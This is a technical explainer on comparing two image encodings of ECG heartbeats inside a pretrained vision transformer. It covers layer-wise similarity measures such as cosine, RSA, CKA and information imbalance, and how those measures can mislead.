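# Comparing Two Encodings of the Same Signal Layer by Layer in a Pretrained Vision Transformer

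## What does it mean to give one vision transformer two encodings of the same signal?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and updates those lists through a series of layers until they can be used to make a decision about the image. It takes only images, so to use one on a signal such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity), a researcher must first turn the signal into an image. An encoding, or rendering, is a fixed rule for doing this, and there are many possible encodings. Two images made from the same signal by different encodings are called paired renderings. If a researcher passes both through the same network and compares the numbers inside it layer by layer, any difference must come from the encodings, because the signal is the same.

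### One heartbeat, two drawings

A heartbeat is usually drawn as a thin black trace. It has a sharp spike where the heart's main pumping chambers activate and a lower, wider bump, the T wave, where they recover. The time from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave is the QT interval. An interval that is too long for the person's heart rate indicates a risk of a dangerous rhythm called Torsades de Pointes.

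In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) drew each beat twice at the same scale and position, once as a plain trace and once with colour filling the area under the trace. *Vision-language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images* (Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi, 2026) describes the colour scale, which has nine bands of 40 milliseconds each, running from purple through blue, green, yellow and orange to dark red. The seventh band, dark orange, is placed at the QT value that marks the risk threshold for that beat's heart rate on a clinical chart called the QT nomogram. Every coloured image contains all nine bands, so a risky beat differs from a safe one in where its T wave falls along the scale.

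Hutchinson and colleagues argue that the colour adds no information because it is a deterministic function of the signal. This is true of the measurements, but the colour also introduces the nomogram, a rule from outside the signal that also supplied the risk labels. Pairing can also be incomplete. Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi analysed 5,035 coloured images and 4,754 colourless ones, so at least 281 coloured images had no colourless counterpart, and a layer-by-layer comparison would have to drop them.

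Most work on signals drawn as images uses other encodings. *Harnessing Vision Models for Time Series Analysis* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the common ones, two of which come from *Imaging Time-Series to Improve Classification and Imputation* (Wang and Oates, 2015).

- Line plot: time runs across, the value runs up, and a line joins the points.
- Heatmap: the values themselves become pixel colours, often after someone has cut the signal into equal segments and stacked them.
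- Spectrogram: a window slides along the signal, and each pixel shows how strong one frequency is at one moment.
- Gramian angular field: each value x, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1 or between 0 and 1, becomes an angle φ = arccos(x), and the pixel for times i and j holds cos(φᵢ + φⱼ) or, in a second version, sin(φᵢ − φⱼ).
- Markov transition field: the values go into bins, and the pixel for times i and j holds the probability that the signal steps from the bin it occupies at i to the bin it occupies at j.
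- Recurrence plot: the pixel for times i and j is on if the short stretches of signal starting at i and at j are closer than a threshold.

Some of these encodings lose part of the signal. Each diagonal pixel of the summed Gramian angular field holds cos(2φ) = 2x² − 1, because i equals j there. This determines x if the signal's values ran from 0 to 1, but leaves its sign unknown if they ran from −1 to 1. Wang and Oates found it very hard to recover even a rough version of the signal from a Markov transition field. A recurrence plot records only whether two stretches of the signal are near each other. So when a network processes a line plot and a Markov transition field differently, the reason may be mainly missing information rather than visual style.

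The layout also changes. In a line plot, each column represents one moment, while in a Gramian angular field each pixel represents a pair of moments, so squares in the same position cover unrelated things in the two images. The two heartbeat drawings avoid this problem, which is partly why Hutchinson and colleagues chose them.

An encoding also includes small drawing choices. *From ECG Signals to Representative-Morphology Heatmaps for Biometric Recognition* (2026) pairs a trace with a heatmap of the same ECG summary, both 224 by 224 pixels. The trace has a line width of 0.6 and no axes. The heatmap's colour range runs from the lowest to the highest value of each summary, so the same shade can represent different amplitudes in two recordings.

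### Through the model, step by step

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. Its base-size model cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, 14 across and 14 down, each 16 by 16 pixels. A grey image goes in with its values copied into all three colour channels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix E maps to a patch token, a vector that also has 768 entries. The model includes one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and later gathers information from all the patches. Each of the 197 positions also receives its own learned position vector, which for a patch marks where in the image it came from.

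Twelve blocks follow. (Block and layer mean the same thing here.) Writing z for the whole set of 197 vectors and LN for a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one block computes

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

In the attention step, each token receives a weighted mix of information from all 197 tokens. Twelve heads compute such mixes in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP, or feed-forward step, is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's vector, so after the twelfth block each vector equals its starting value plus 24 updates. The model then normalises the class token and passes it to an output layer, which gives a score for each category.

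When the black trace and the coloured trace pass through the same model, their token vectors at a given depth differ by some amount δ. Before the first block, the position vectors cancel, so δ for each patch is the difference in pixels multiplied by E. It is zero for patches where the drawings agree, such as an empty corner, and for the class token, which has not yet received anything from the image. The first attention step mixes all the tokens, so from then on δ can be nonzero everywhere. The starting difference also stays in the running sum unless a later update cancels it. This is one reason to be cautious about smooth curves over depth, and *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) warns that high similarity between the layers of a vision transformer may partly reflect this carrying-forward.

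If the researcher normalizes every image with the same fixed constants, the empty corners of the two drawings enter the model with identical values. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From Images to Signals*, instead subtract each image's own mean and divide by its own standard deviation. Colour under the T wave changes both statistics, so even the empty corners would then differ.

### Why a model trained on photographs

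Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection before training it for a specific task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs to classify images, using collections that ranged from 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories to 303 million in 18,000. Other models learn from pictures paired with captions, or from pictures alone. To adapt a pretrained network to new categories, a user replaces its output layer. The user can then fine-tune the network, which means continuing to train its existing weights on the new task, or freeze it, which means leaving those weights unchanged.

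People reuse these models for signals because labelled signals are scarce. Hutchinson and colleagues, for example, had training ECGs from 22 volunteers. Ni and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many images may already have learned patterns such as trends, periods and spikes, since any row of pixels is itself a series of continuous values. That remains a conjecture, but pretraining can improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on Gramian angular fields of gesture recordings and classified 88.4% correctly. The same architecture trained from scratch reached 73.4%, less than the 78.6% they got by replacing the whole transformer with a single linear layer. On that dataset, the gain came from the pretraining, and the architecture alone didn't help. On another dataset, the pretrained model reached only 67.4%, compared with 65.0% when trained from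 scratch.

Fine-tuning is not always necessary. In *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025), Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues kept the transformer frozen, fed it grey images of stacked signal segments, and trained only a linear classifier on the vectors from one hidden layer. They reached 81.6% accuracy over 128 datasets, compared with 80.1% for the best model built specifically for such signals. *Stress Classification from ECG Signals Using Vision Transformer* (2026) applies a model trained on photographs, with 16-pixel patches, to ECG spectrograms.

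### One model or two copies

Two experimental designs are described in similar terms but support different comparisons. In the one-model design, the same network, with the same weights, receives both encodings. Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi used this design with BiomedCLIP, a frozen model pretrained on fifteen million biomedical images with their captions, but they examined only its final output vectors. In the two-copy design, researchers fine-tune a separate copy of one pretrained network on each encoding. Hutchinson and colleagues did this with ResNet-18. It is a convolutional network, an older kind of image model that slides small filters over the picture.

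When one model processes both encodings, the same weights produce entry 37 of each resulting vector. The two vectors therefore share coordinates, and subtracting one from the other is meaningful. This also holds if the model is fine-tuned rather than frozen, as long as the same fine-tuned model receives both encodings.

Two copies of a network are not guaranteed to use the same coordinates. Suppose one network represents two heartbeats as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents the same two as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second network's vectors are the first's rotated by 90 degrees. The distance between the heartbeats is unchanged, and a later layer can undo the rotation, so both networks can give identical answers. But the two vectors for the same heartbeat are at right angles, so comparing them number by number would show no similarity.

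Two pretrained vision transformers can arrange the same images similarly but along different axes. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two base-size models pretrained on different image collections. The models were very similar by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two representations arrange the same items relative to one another. By cosine similarity, which compares the raw vectors entry by entry, they were almost unrelated until the researchers rotated one set of vectors to fit the other. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) also allows for a rotation when matching the layers of different vision transformers, on the grounds that the running sum has no privileged axes.

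Those models were pretrained separately, whereas two fine-tuned copies of one model start with the same coordinates. How far they drift apart has to be measured. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned a pretrained convolutional network, ResNet-50, twice on the same chest X-rays. From the first stage to the last, the CKA between the two copies was 0.67, 0.82, 0.61, 0.41 and 0.16. They also found that they could move in a straight line from one copy's weights to the other's without a drop in performance, which suggests that the copies had stayed close. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one starting point can settle into a few separate groups, with a drop in performance along the straight line from one group to another.

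In the X-ray comparison, the two copies diverged in the last stage even though they had trained on identical images. A late gap between a trace-trained copy and a colour-trained copy is therefore hard to attribute to the encoding without also measuring the gap between two trace-trained copies.

Some studies fall between the designs. Hutchinson and colleagues froze the early stages of both networks and fine-tuned only the later ones, so the two copies have the same weights up to the middle and can differ only after it.

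### Different, used, or visible in the output

The question "Where does the encoding make a difference?" can mean three things: where the internal states first differ, where the model uses the difference, and whether the output changes.

In the one-model design, the architecture largely determines where the states first differ. Coloured patches differ before the first block, and the class token can start to differ in the first block. The size of the gap at each depth still has to be measured against a familiar one, such as the gap between two different heartbeats.

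Showing that the model uses a difference between the encodings is harder, because the difference can remain in the running sum without affecting any later step that matters. One common tool is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property, such as the risk label, from one layer's vectors while the network stays frozen. If the probe predicts well on new signals, the property can be recovered from a weighted sum of that layer's values. This shows that the information is available, but not that the model relies on it.

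In BiomedCLIP, for example, colour helped probes classify the images but made little difference when the frozen model classified them by matching them to text. Probes on its image vectors, with a few text-matching scores added, reached an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the hit rates on risky and safe beats) of 0.903 for coloured images and 0.825 for colourless ones. When Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi had the model match images to one-word descriptions of T-wave shape instead, it put about 99% or more of them in the high-risk class, with or without colour.

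To show that a model uses particular information, a researcher has to intervene. Hutchinson and colleagues altered regions of the image and observed the effect on predicted risk. Researchers can also intervene inside the network with activation patching, which copies one layer's vectors from the coloured run into the plain run to test whether the output changes. This is straightforward within one model because both runs share the same coordinates, but between two copies of the model, the copied vectors may represent something different in the layers that receive them.

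A linear output layer scores a category by taking the dot product of the final vector and a list of weights w. The two drawings' scores differ by w · δ, where δ is the difference between their final vectors after the last normalisation. Only the part of δ along w affects the score, so a small δ in that direction can change a close decision, while even a large δ at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

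The size of the difference between two encodings' internal representations doesn't reliably predict its effect on the output. *VEIL* (Sooraj, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained separate convolutional networks on line, area, bar and scatter charts of the same signals. Across 31 datasets, the accuracies of the four encodings spanned only 0.023, yet on one dataset, FordB, the CKA between their representations was as low as 0.44. Two encodings with equal accuracy can still produce errors on different signals, so their outputs have to be compared signal by signal.

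## How is similarity measured at each layer?

Comparing the encodings layer by layer gives one similarity score per layer, and the curve of those scores against depth is called the layer profile. Most of the formulas come from studies that give two different networks the same images. They also apply here, where one network receives two different images of the same signal, because they only need two tables of numbers in which row i stands for the same item. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys dozens of such measures. They differ mainly in which changes to the tables leave the score the same, which determines what a rise or fall in the profile can mean.

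### From paired images to a profile

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose n signals, such as 1,000 heartbeats, and draw each one with both encodings.
2. Run all 2n images through the same frozen model and store the token vectors after every block.
3. Reduce each image to one vector per block, either the class token or the average of the patch tokens. For the base-size model this gives two tables per block, X for encoding A and Y for encoding B, each with n rows and 768 columns.
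4. Subtract from every column of X its mean over the n signals, then do the same separately for Y.
5. Compute a similarity score from X and Y at each block.
6. Plot the scores against depth.

For 1,000 heartbeats and twelve blocks, the tables hold about 18 million numbers. Keeping all 197 tokens per image would raise this to 3.6 billion, which is one reason to reduce each image to a single vector.

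The choice of vector affects the result. The class token starts out identical for every image, so a class-token profile has no score until after block 1. The patch average has a score from the start, but it dilutes local differences. If two drawings differ in 20 of the 196 patches, their averages initially differ by only about a tenth of the mean difference in those 20 patches. But averaging also removes position, which helps when the layouts don't match, as with a line plot and a Gramian angular field.

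In the standard design, only the class token goes on to the output layer, so a change that first appears in the patch average after the twelfth and final block can't have altered the model's answer.

### Comparing the two vectors of one signal

The simplest score compares the two vectors that the model produces for the same heartbeat. For vectors x and y, the cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

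where ‖x‖ is the length of x. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries:

r(x, y) = cos(x − x̄, y − ȳ)

This subtraction is natural in a vision transformer because layer normalisation also subtracts each vector's own mean before rescaling it. The Pearson correlation of two token vectors therefore equals their cosine after normalisation, before the learned scale and offset are applied.

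Both scores require shared coordinates, which the one-model design provides. For two fine-tuned copies of a model, Klabunde and colleagues describe an aligned version that rotates one table to best fit the other before taking the cosines.

Centring (step 4) can change a cosine more than the encoding does. Suppose encoding A puts four heartbeats at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and encoding B puts each at the opposite point. The cosine between each heartbeat's two vectors is −1. Now add 10 to the first coordinate of all eight vectors, as might happen if the model responds strongly to anything that looks like a graph. The first heartbeat is now at (11, 0) in A and (9, 0) in B, and the average cosine over the four heartbeats is 0.99. Centring each encoding separately returns the average to −1.

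Pooling the two encodings before centring can cause the opposite error. Suppose B arranges the four heartbeats exactly as A does, but we add 10 to every first coordinate in A and subtract 10 from every first coordinate in B. The mean of all eight vectors is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the average cosine is −0.99. With separate centring, it is 1. A constant offset between the encodings, such as a general response to colour, can therefore make the cosine strongly negative even when the model arranges the heartbeats identically in both.

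Separate centring has a drawback too, because it discards the offset, which may matter. The offset adds the same amount to every heartbeat's score for a given category, which could push many scores over a decision threshold. A careful study would report the offset's size alongside the centred profile.

An average also doesn't show how much the scores vary. A mean cosine of 0.5 could come from 1,000 heartbeats that all score 0.5, or from 750 that score 1 and 250 that score −1. Because each heartbeat has its own score, a researcher can see which ones changed.

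### Comparing how the signals are arranged

Another approach is to check whether heartbeats that are close together under encoding A are also close together under encoding B, without directly comparing the two vectors of any one heartbeat.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, does this with distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that it describes a representation by the matrix of distances between the responses to different stimuli. This makes it possible to compare a brain with a model, or two stages of the same model. With Euclidean distance, the calculation is

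d_A(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and d_B(i, j) = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ for every pair i < j

RSA = Spearman correlation of d_A and d_B

A thousand heartbeats give 499,500 pairs. Spearman correlation ranks the pairs by distance under each encoding, then takes the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. The score is 1 if the pairs have the same order from nearest to farthest under both encodings, and −1 if the order is reversed.

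As Klabunde and colleagues describe, the original version measured the similarity of two items by Pearson correlation. Rotating the whole representation can change this correlation, because rotation changes the mean of each vector's entries, but it doesn't change Euclidean distances.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products between items instead of ranked distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. For centred tables X and Y, the linear version is

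CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

where the prime swaps rows and columns and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. The numerator looks like a comparison of columns, but it also equals the sum, over all pairs of items i and j, of (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ). It is large when the same pairs have large dot products under both encodings. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two item-by-item matrices.

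For the four heartbeats under encoding A, X′X is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √8. If encoding B is A rotated by any angle, the numerator ‖Y′X‖² is 8 and the denominator is √8 × √8 = 8, so CKA is 1.

Now let B stretch the first axis threefold, putting the heartbeats at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Y′X has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 36 + 4 = 40. Y′Y has 18 and 2, so its norm is √328 ≈ 18.1, and the denominator is √8 × 18.1 ≈ 51.2. CKA is 40/51.2 ≈ 0.78. For a stretch by any factor s, the formula becomes

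CKA = (s² + 1) / √(2(s⁴ + 1))

CKA approaches 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 as s grows, while the order of the four heartbeats along each axis stays the same. So CKA can fall from 1 to 0.78 merely because the model spreads the heartbeats farther apart on one property under encoding B, without changing their order.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA sensitive to stretching. They proved that a score that stays the same under every reversible linear transformation, including stretching, can't distinguish between representations once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are items. The proof assumes that no item's vector is a linear combination of the others. Under that assumption, such a score couldn't distinguish between representations of 500 heartbeats with 768 entries per vector. They also argue that the relative sizes of the directions carry information, since networks trained from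 different random starting weights develop similar large directions.

RSA responds differently to the same stretch. Under encoding A, the heartbeats at (0, 1) and (0, −1) are 2 apart, tied for the farthest pair. After the threefold stretch they are still 2 apart, but they are now the closest pair because all the others have moved farther apart. The Spearman correlation over the six pairs is 0. As the stretch factor increases from a gentler stretch, the correlation stays at 0.98 until the factor reaches √3 ≈ 1.73, then falls to 0 because four tied pairs overtake this pair at once. A set of 499,500 pairs would have fewer such ties, so its correlation would change more gradually. The stretch greatly changed the order of the pairs by distance, even though it kept the items in the same order along each axis.

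CKA and RSA are more closely related than this contrast suggests. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA equals a version of RSA that uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the rows and columns of both distance matrices, and compares them by cosine. For the stretched heartbeats, this version also gives 0.78, but it gives 0.84 without the centring. The difference is larger in Williams's three-item example, where CKA is 0 but the uncentred score is about one third. The equivalence doesn't cover RSA with rank correlation, which is why the same stretch can score 0.78 on CKA and 0 on rank-based RSA. "RSA" scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

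### Comparing only the nearest neighbours

Distances between very different heartbeats can dominate CKA and RSA, although a researcher may care more about whether similar heartbeats stay together. Information imbalance, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced, uses only the nearest neighbour of each item:

Δ(A → B) = (2/n) × the average rank, under B, of each item's nearest neighbour under A

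For each heartbeat, the other heartbeats are ranked from nearest to farthest using the vectors from encoding B. The measure takes the rank of the heartbeat that was nearest under encoding A, averages these ranks over all n heartbeats, and multiplies the average by 2/n. Perfect agreement gives 2/n, which is close to 0 for a large set, and unrelated arrangements give about 1. A low value therefore means high similarity, the opposite of CKA. For 1,000 heartbeats, a value of 0.10 means that the nearest neighbour under A ranks 50th on average under B.

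The formula uses ranks, so multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change the result. *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021) adds that the measure also suits nonlinear relationships, where one arrangement is a bent version of the other, because it focuses on nearest neighbours.

Information imbalance is also directional, unlike cosine, RSA and CKA. Glielmo and colleagues give the example of points with two independent coordinates, x and y. Points that are close in both coordinates are also close in x, but points that are close in x can be far apart in y. The imbalance is therefore lower from (x, y) to x than from x to (x, y). Low values in both directions mean that the two arrangements are equivalent, and values near 1 in both directions mean that they are independent. If the value is low from one arrangement to the other but high in reverse, the first contains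 the information in the second. If both values are moderate, each arrangement contains some information that the other lacks.

This asymmetry is useful when an encoding loses part of the signal, because it can show which representation contains more information, whereas a symmetric score would show only that the two differ. If the model retains the sign of the values from a line plot but cannot recover it from a Gramian angular field, the imbalance should be lower from line plot to field than from field to line plot.

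Frozen vision models do produce such asymmetries. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) compared layers of four pretrained models on 10,000 photographs. Three were transformers: a ViT trained to classify images, DINOv2, which learned mostly without labels, and iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel. The imbalance from an early iGPT layer to one of DINOv2's last layers reached 0.92, close to the value for unrelated representations. The imbalance from a late DINOv2 layer to iGPT's layers was 0.6 or lower. They conclude that DINOv2's late layers hold information that the other models lack. Because they compared different models on identical images, their results support the method but don't predict how two encodings would compare within one model.

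A heartbeat's nearest neighbour may often be another beat from the same person, so a low imbalance could mean only that both encodings preserve the person's identity. Restricting the search to beats from other people would test this.

### Which scores can change sign

The table lists which changes to one encoding's vectors leave each score the same. A rotation turns all the vectors together, a rescaling multiplies them all by the same positive number, and a shift adds the same vector to each.

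| Score | Same after rotation? | Same after rescaling? | Same after a shift? | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine per item, uncentred | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cosine per item, each encoding centred | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pearson correlation per item, no other centring | No | Yes | Only if the shift is equal in every entry | Yes |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
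| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information imbalance (Euclidean distance) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ordinary linear CKA has a squared quantity on top and norms below, so it lies between 0 and 1. A CKA profile can fall and rise again, but it can't turn negative, and a report of a sign reversal in the last layers must rest on some other score. There is one small exception. Klabunde and colleagues note the importance of a debiased estimate of CKA, particularly when there are fewer items than vector entries. An unbiased estimate of a quantity near zero must sometimes fall below zero, so slightly negative values there are noise. (The next section takes up the bias and other failures of CKA.)

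Some of the scores can be negative, but a negative value doesn't always mean the same thing. Here are the four heartbeats under four versions of encoding B. The last version puts the first two heartbeats at (1, 0) and the other two at (−1, 0).

| Encoding B compared with A | Average cosine | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every item at the opposite point | −1 | 1 | 1 |
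| First axis stretched threefold | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Items regrouped into two pairs | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When every heartbeat moves to the opposite point, the cosine is −1 while RSA and CKA stay at 1. If this happened in the class token just before a linear output layer, the model would rank the four heartbeats in reverse order for any category in which their scores differ. In the regrouped version, pairs that were farthest apart under A share a point under B, so RSA is −1. The average cosine is 0 because one heartbeat keeps its direction, one reverses and two turn by 90 degrees.

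Information imbalance exceeds 1, its equivalent of a negative value, when nearest neighbours under one encoding are farther apart under the other than expected by chance. Glielmo and colleagues treat 0 to 1 as the normal range, so a profile that stays clearly above 1 would be worth investigating.

### Does cosine agree with CKA?

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) found in *Tracing Representation Progression* that cosine similarity and CKA agree across the layers of a single transformer. They trained DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with twelve layers and 384 entries per vector, from scratch on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. For each image, they took the class token at every layer, subtracted the mean over all images, and computed its cosine with the same image's class token at the last layer. They then averaged the cosines over the images and compared the resulting curve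 with CKA.

The CKA and cosine curves both rose towards the last layer. Since CKA stays the same under rotation and cosine doesn't, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the representation rotates little or not at all from layer to layer. They attribute this to the running sum of updates. To test the explanation, they trained nine-layer networks without attention on MNIST. CKA again tracked accuracy from layer to layer in networks with the running sum, but matched neither the cosine nor the accuracy in networks without it. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025), a version submitted to ICLR 2025, also reports negative cosines between distant layers for a few images, although almost all the averages were zero or above.

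This is good evidence about comparisons between depths, but it doesn't settle how to compare two encodings. Jiang and colleagues compared vectors from the same forward pass, where the last vector is the earlier one plus what the later blocks added. The vectors for a black trace and a coloured trace at the same depth come from separate forward passes, so neither is built by adding to the other. The shared weights give them the same coordinates, but the model can still represent the QT interval along one direction for black traces and along another for coloured ones. CKA could then be close to 1 while the cosine is close to 0.

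The theory behind the finding also doesn't determine whether two encodings become more similar to each other. Jiang and colleagues prove that similarity to the last layer rises steadily if each vector moves in a straight line from its first position to its last. Suppose the class token starts at (1, 0) for both drawings of a heartbeat, then moves in a straight line to (0, 1) for the black trace and to (0, −1) for the coloured one. Each vector becomes steadily more similar to its own final position, as the theorem predicts, but the uncentred cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 at the start to 0 halfway and −1 at the end.

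Studies of images and their captions are closer to this problem, since a caption also presents an image's content in another form. *Tracing Representation Progression* measured cosines in CLIP, whose separate image and text networks are trained to give matching pairs similar vectors. The similarity between images and short text labels rose with depth but wasn't close to 1 even at the last layer. Neighbour-based scores can show strong agreement even where cosines can't be computed directly. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) reports an information imbalance of only about 0.10 from DeepSeek-V3, a language model given captions, to DINOv2, given the matching photographs. The lowest value between CLIP's two networks was about 0.25. These comparisons use a separate network for each form, so they don't show how large the discrepancy would be within one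 vision transformer.

A researcher can measure that discrepancy by computing the cosine profile before and after applying the best-fitting rotation between the two encodings at each layer. If the cosine is low before the rotation and high after it, the model arranges the heartbeats similarly in both encodings but along different directions. The researcher should fit the rotation on one set of heartbeats and score it on another, because with 768 dimensions a rotation can match a few hundred heartbeats partly by chance.

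## When do similarity scores mislead?

Two tables of random numbers can have a CKA of 0.88, and CKA can be near 0 for two tables on which a classifier performs equally well. These errors have identifiable causes in the formula, and most of the causes can vary from layer to layer. CKA can therefore change across layers even when the relationship between the two encodings stays the same.

### Small samples inflate CKA

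The numerator of linear CKA sums (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ) over all pairs of items, including each item paired with itself. Each self-pair adds ‖xᵢ‖²‖yᵢ‖², which is positive even if the two representations have nothing in common.

Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, in n rows and p columns. Each ‖xᵢ‖² is about p, so the n self-pairs add about np² to the numerator, while the other pairs average out to zero. In the denominator, ‖X′X‖² equals the sum of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all pairs. The self-pairs again give np², and the rest give about n²p, because the dot product of two unrelated random vectors has a mean square of p. The same holds for Y, so

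CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n)

With 768 entries per vector, this is 0.88 for 100 images, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 10,000.

A pretrained model's vectors don't vary equally in all 768 directions, so the real chance level is usually lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact average over all ways of pairing the items:

chance CKA = √(PR(X) PR(Y)) / (n − 1), where PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

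The λ's are the variances along the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which the items vary most, second most and so on. The participation ratio (PR) estimates how many directions a representation effectively uses. If the items vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, PR equals k.

All layers of a vision transformer have vectors of the same length, but their participation ratios can differ. With 100 heartbeats, unrelated representations have an average similarity score of 0.10 at a layer where the ratio is 10 for both encodings, and 0.61 at a layer where it is 60. The score would rise steeply between those layers even though the representations are unrelated at both.

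Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, describe the usual correction, which leaves out the self-pairs. Let K contain the dot products xᵢ · xⱼ and L the dot products yᵢ · yⱼ, with zeros on both diagonals. Write kᵢ for the sum of row i of K and k for the sum of all its entries, and likewise lᵢ and l for L. Then

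H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) + kl / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L))

The second and third terms in the bracket perform the centring. Shi and colleagues prove that this score averages exactly 0 over random pairings, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))). For 100 images the standard deviation is 0.014, so a score of −0.01 is noise.

Debiased CKA can be far below zero in very small sets. For the four heartbeats that encoding B regrouped into two pairs in the previous section, it is −1, while ordinary CKA is 0. Debiased CKA can't fall this low when the items greatly outnumber the directions the model uses. The full numerator is never negative, so the remaining pairs can at most cancel the self-pairs' contribution, whose share shrinks as n grows.

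*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows how much the correction matters in practice. The researchers compared two convolutional networks with brain scans of people viewing the same 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when each image was paired with its own scan than when the researchers shuffled the scans. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled pairs and, in early visual areas, small but positive for the correct pairs.

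Chun and colleagues found that debiased CKA comes out too low when a study records only a sample of a representation's entries, as in brain recordings. Keeping all 768 entries avoids this problem.

### Moving a few points can lower or raise the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to CKA when part of a representation moves. Take a centred table X and make a copy in which a fraction ρ of the items, at most half, stays in place while the rest move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

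ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the items that stayed‖² / (mean of ‖x‖² over all items) × √PR(X)

Almost all of the copy's variation ends up along the line between the moved items and the others, so CKA depends only on how strongly X separates those two groups.

The formula also applies to a single outlier, because moving every item but one has the same effect as moving that one in the opposite direction. For 1,000 heartbeats with a participation ratio of 25, moving one heartbeat of typical length far enough would reduce CKA from 1 to about 0.005.

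To test this on a real network, Davari and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer's vectors for 10,000 images, then moved a subset of the vectors in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered sets of vectors fell to almost 0, but the classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly in both. Moving a single image's vector also lowered CKA, but the vector had to move much farther. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also reports that CKA falls under changes that leave the classes linearly separable.

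Training can produce such shifts too. Davari and colleagues retrained the network to preserve its outputs while making its chart of CKA between layers resemble a chosen picture, such as a carrot or a Christmas tree. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. When they instead trained the network to make all its layers score as similar, it partly did this by moving the representations of a group of images from one class away from the rest.

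Colour could cause such a shift. If the model moves the representation of every beat whose T wave reaches the dark orange band a long way in one direction, CKA between the trace and the coloured drawing will fall, even if the shift doesn't affect the model's output.

Outliers that both encodings share have the opposite effect and raise the score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 beats come from a recording with a loose electrode. Under both encodings, the model gives them vectors ten times the usual length, in a direction that no other beat uses. The other 990 beats vary equally in 25 directions, and their arrangement under one encoding is unrelated to their arrangement under the other. CKA is about 0.96, compared with about 0.03 without the ten beats. Debiasing hardly helps, because the ten beats also have large inner products with one another. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar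 effect in large networks, where a few dominant images made the late layers look alike.

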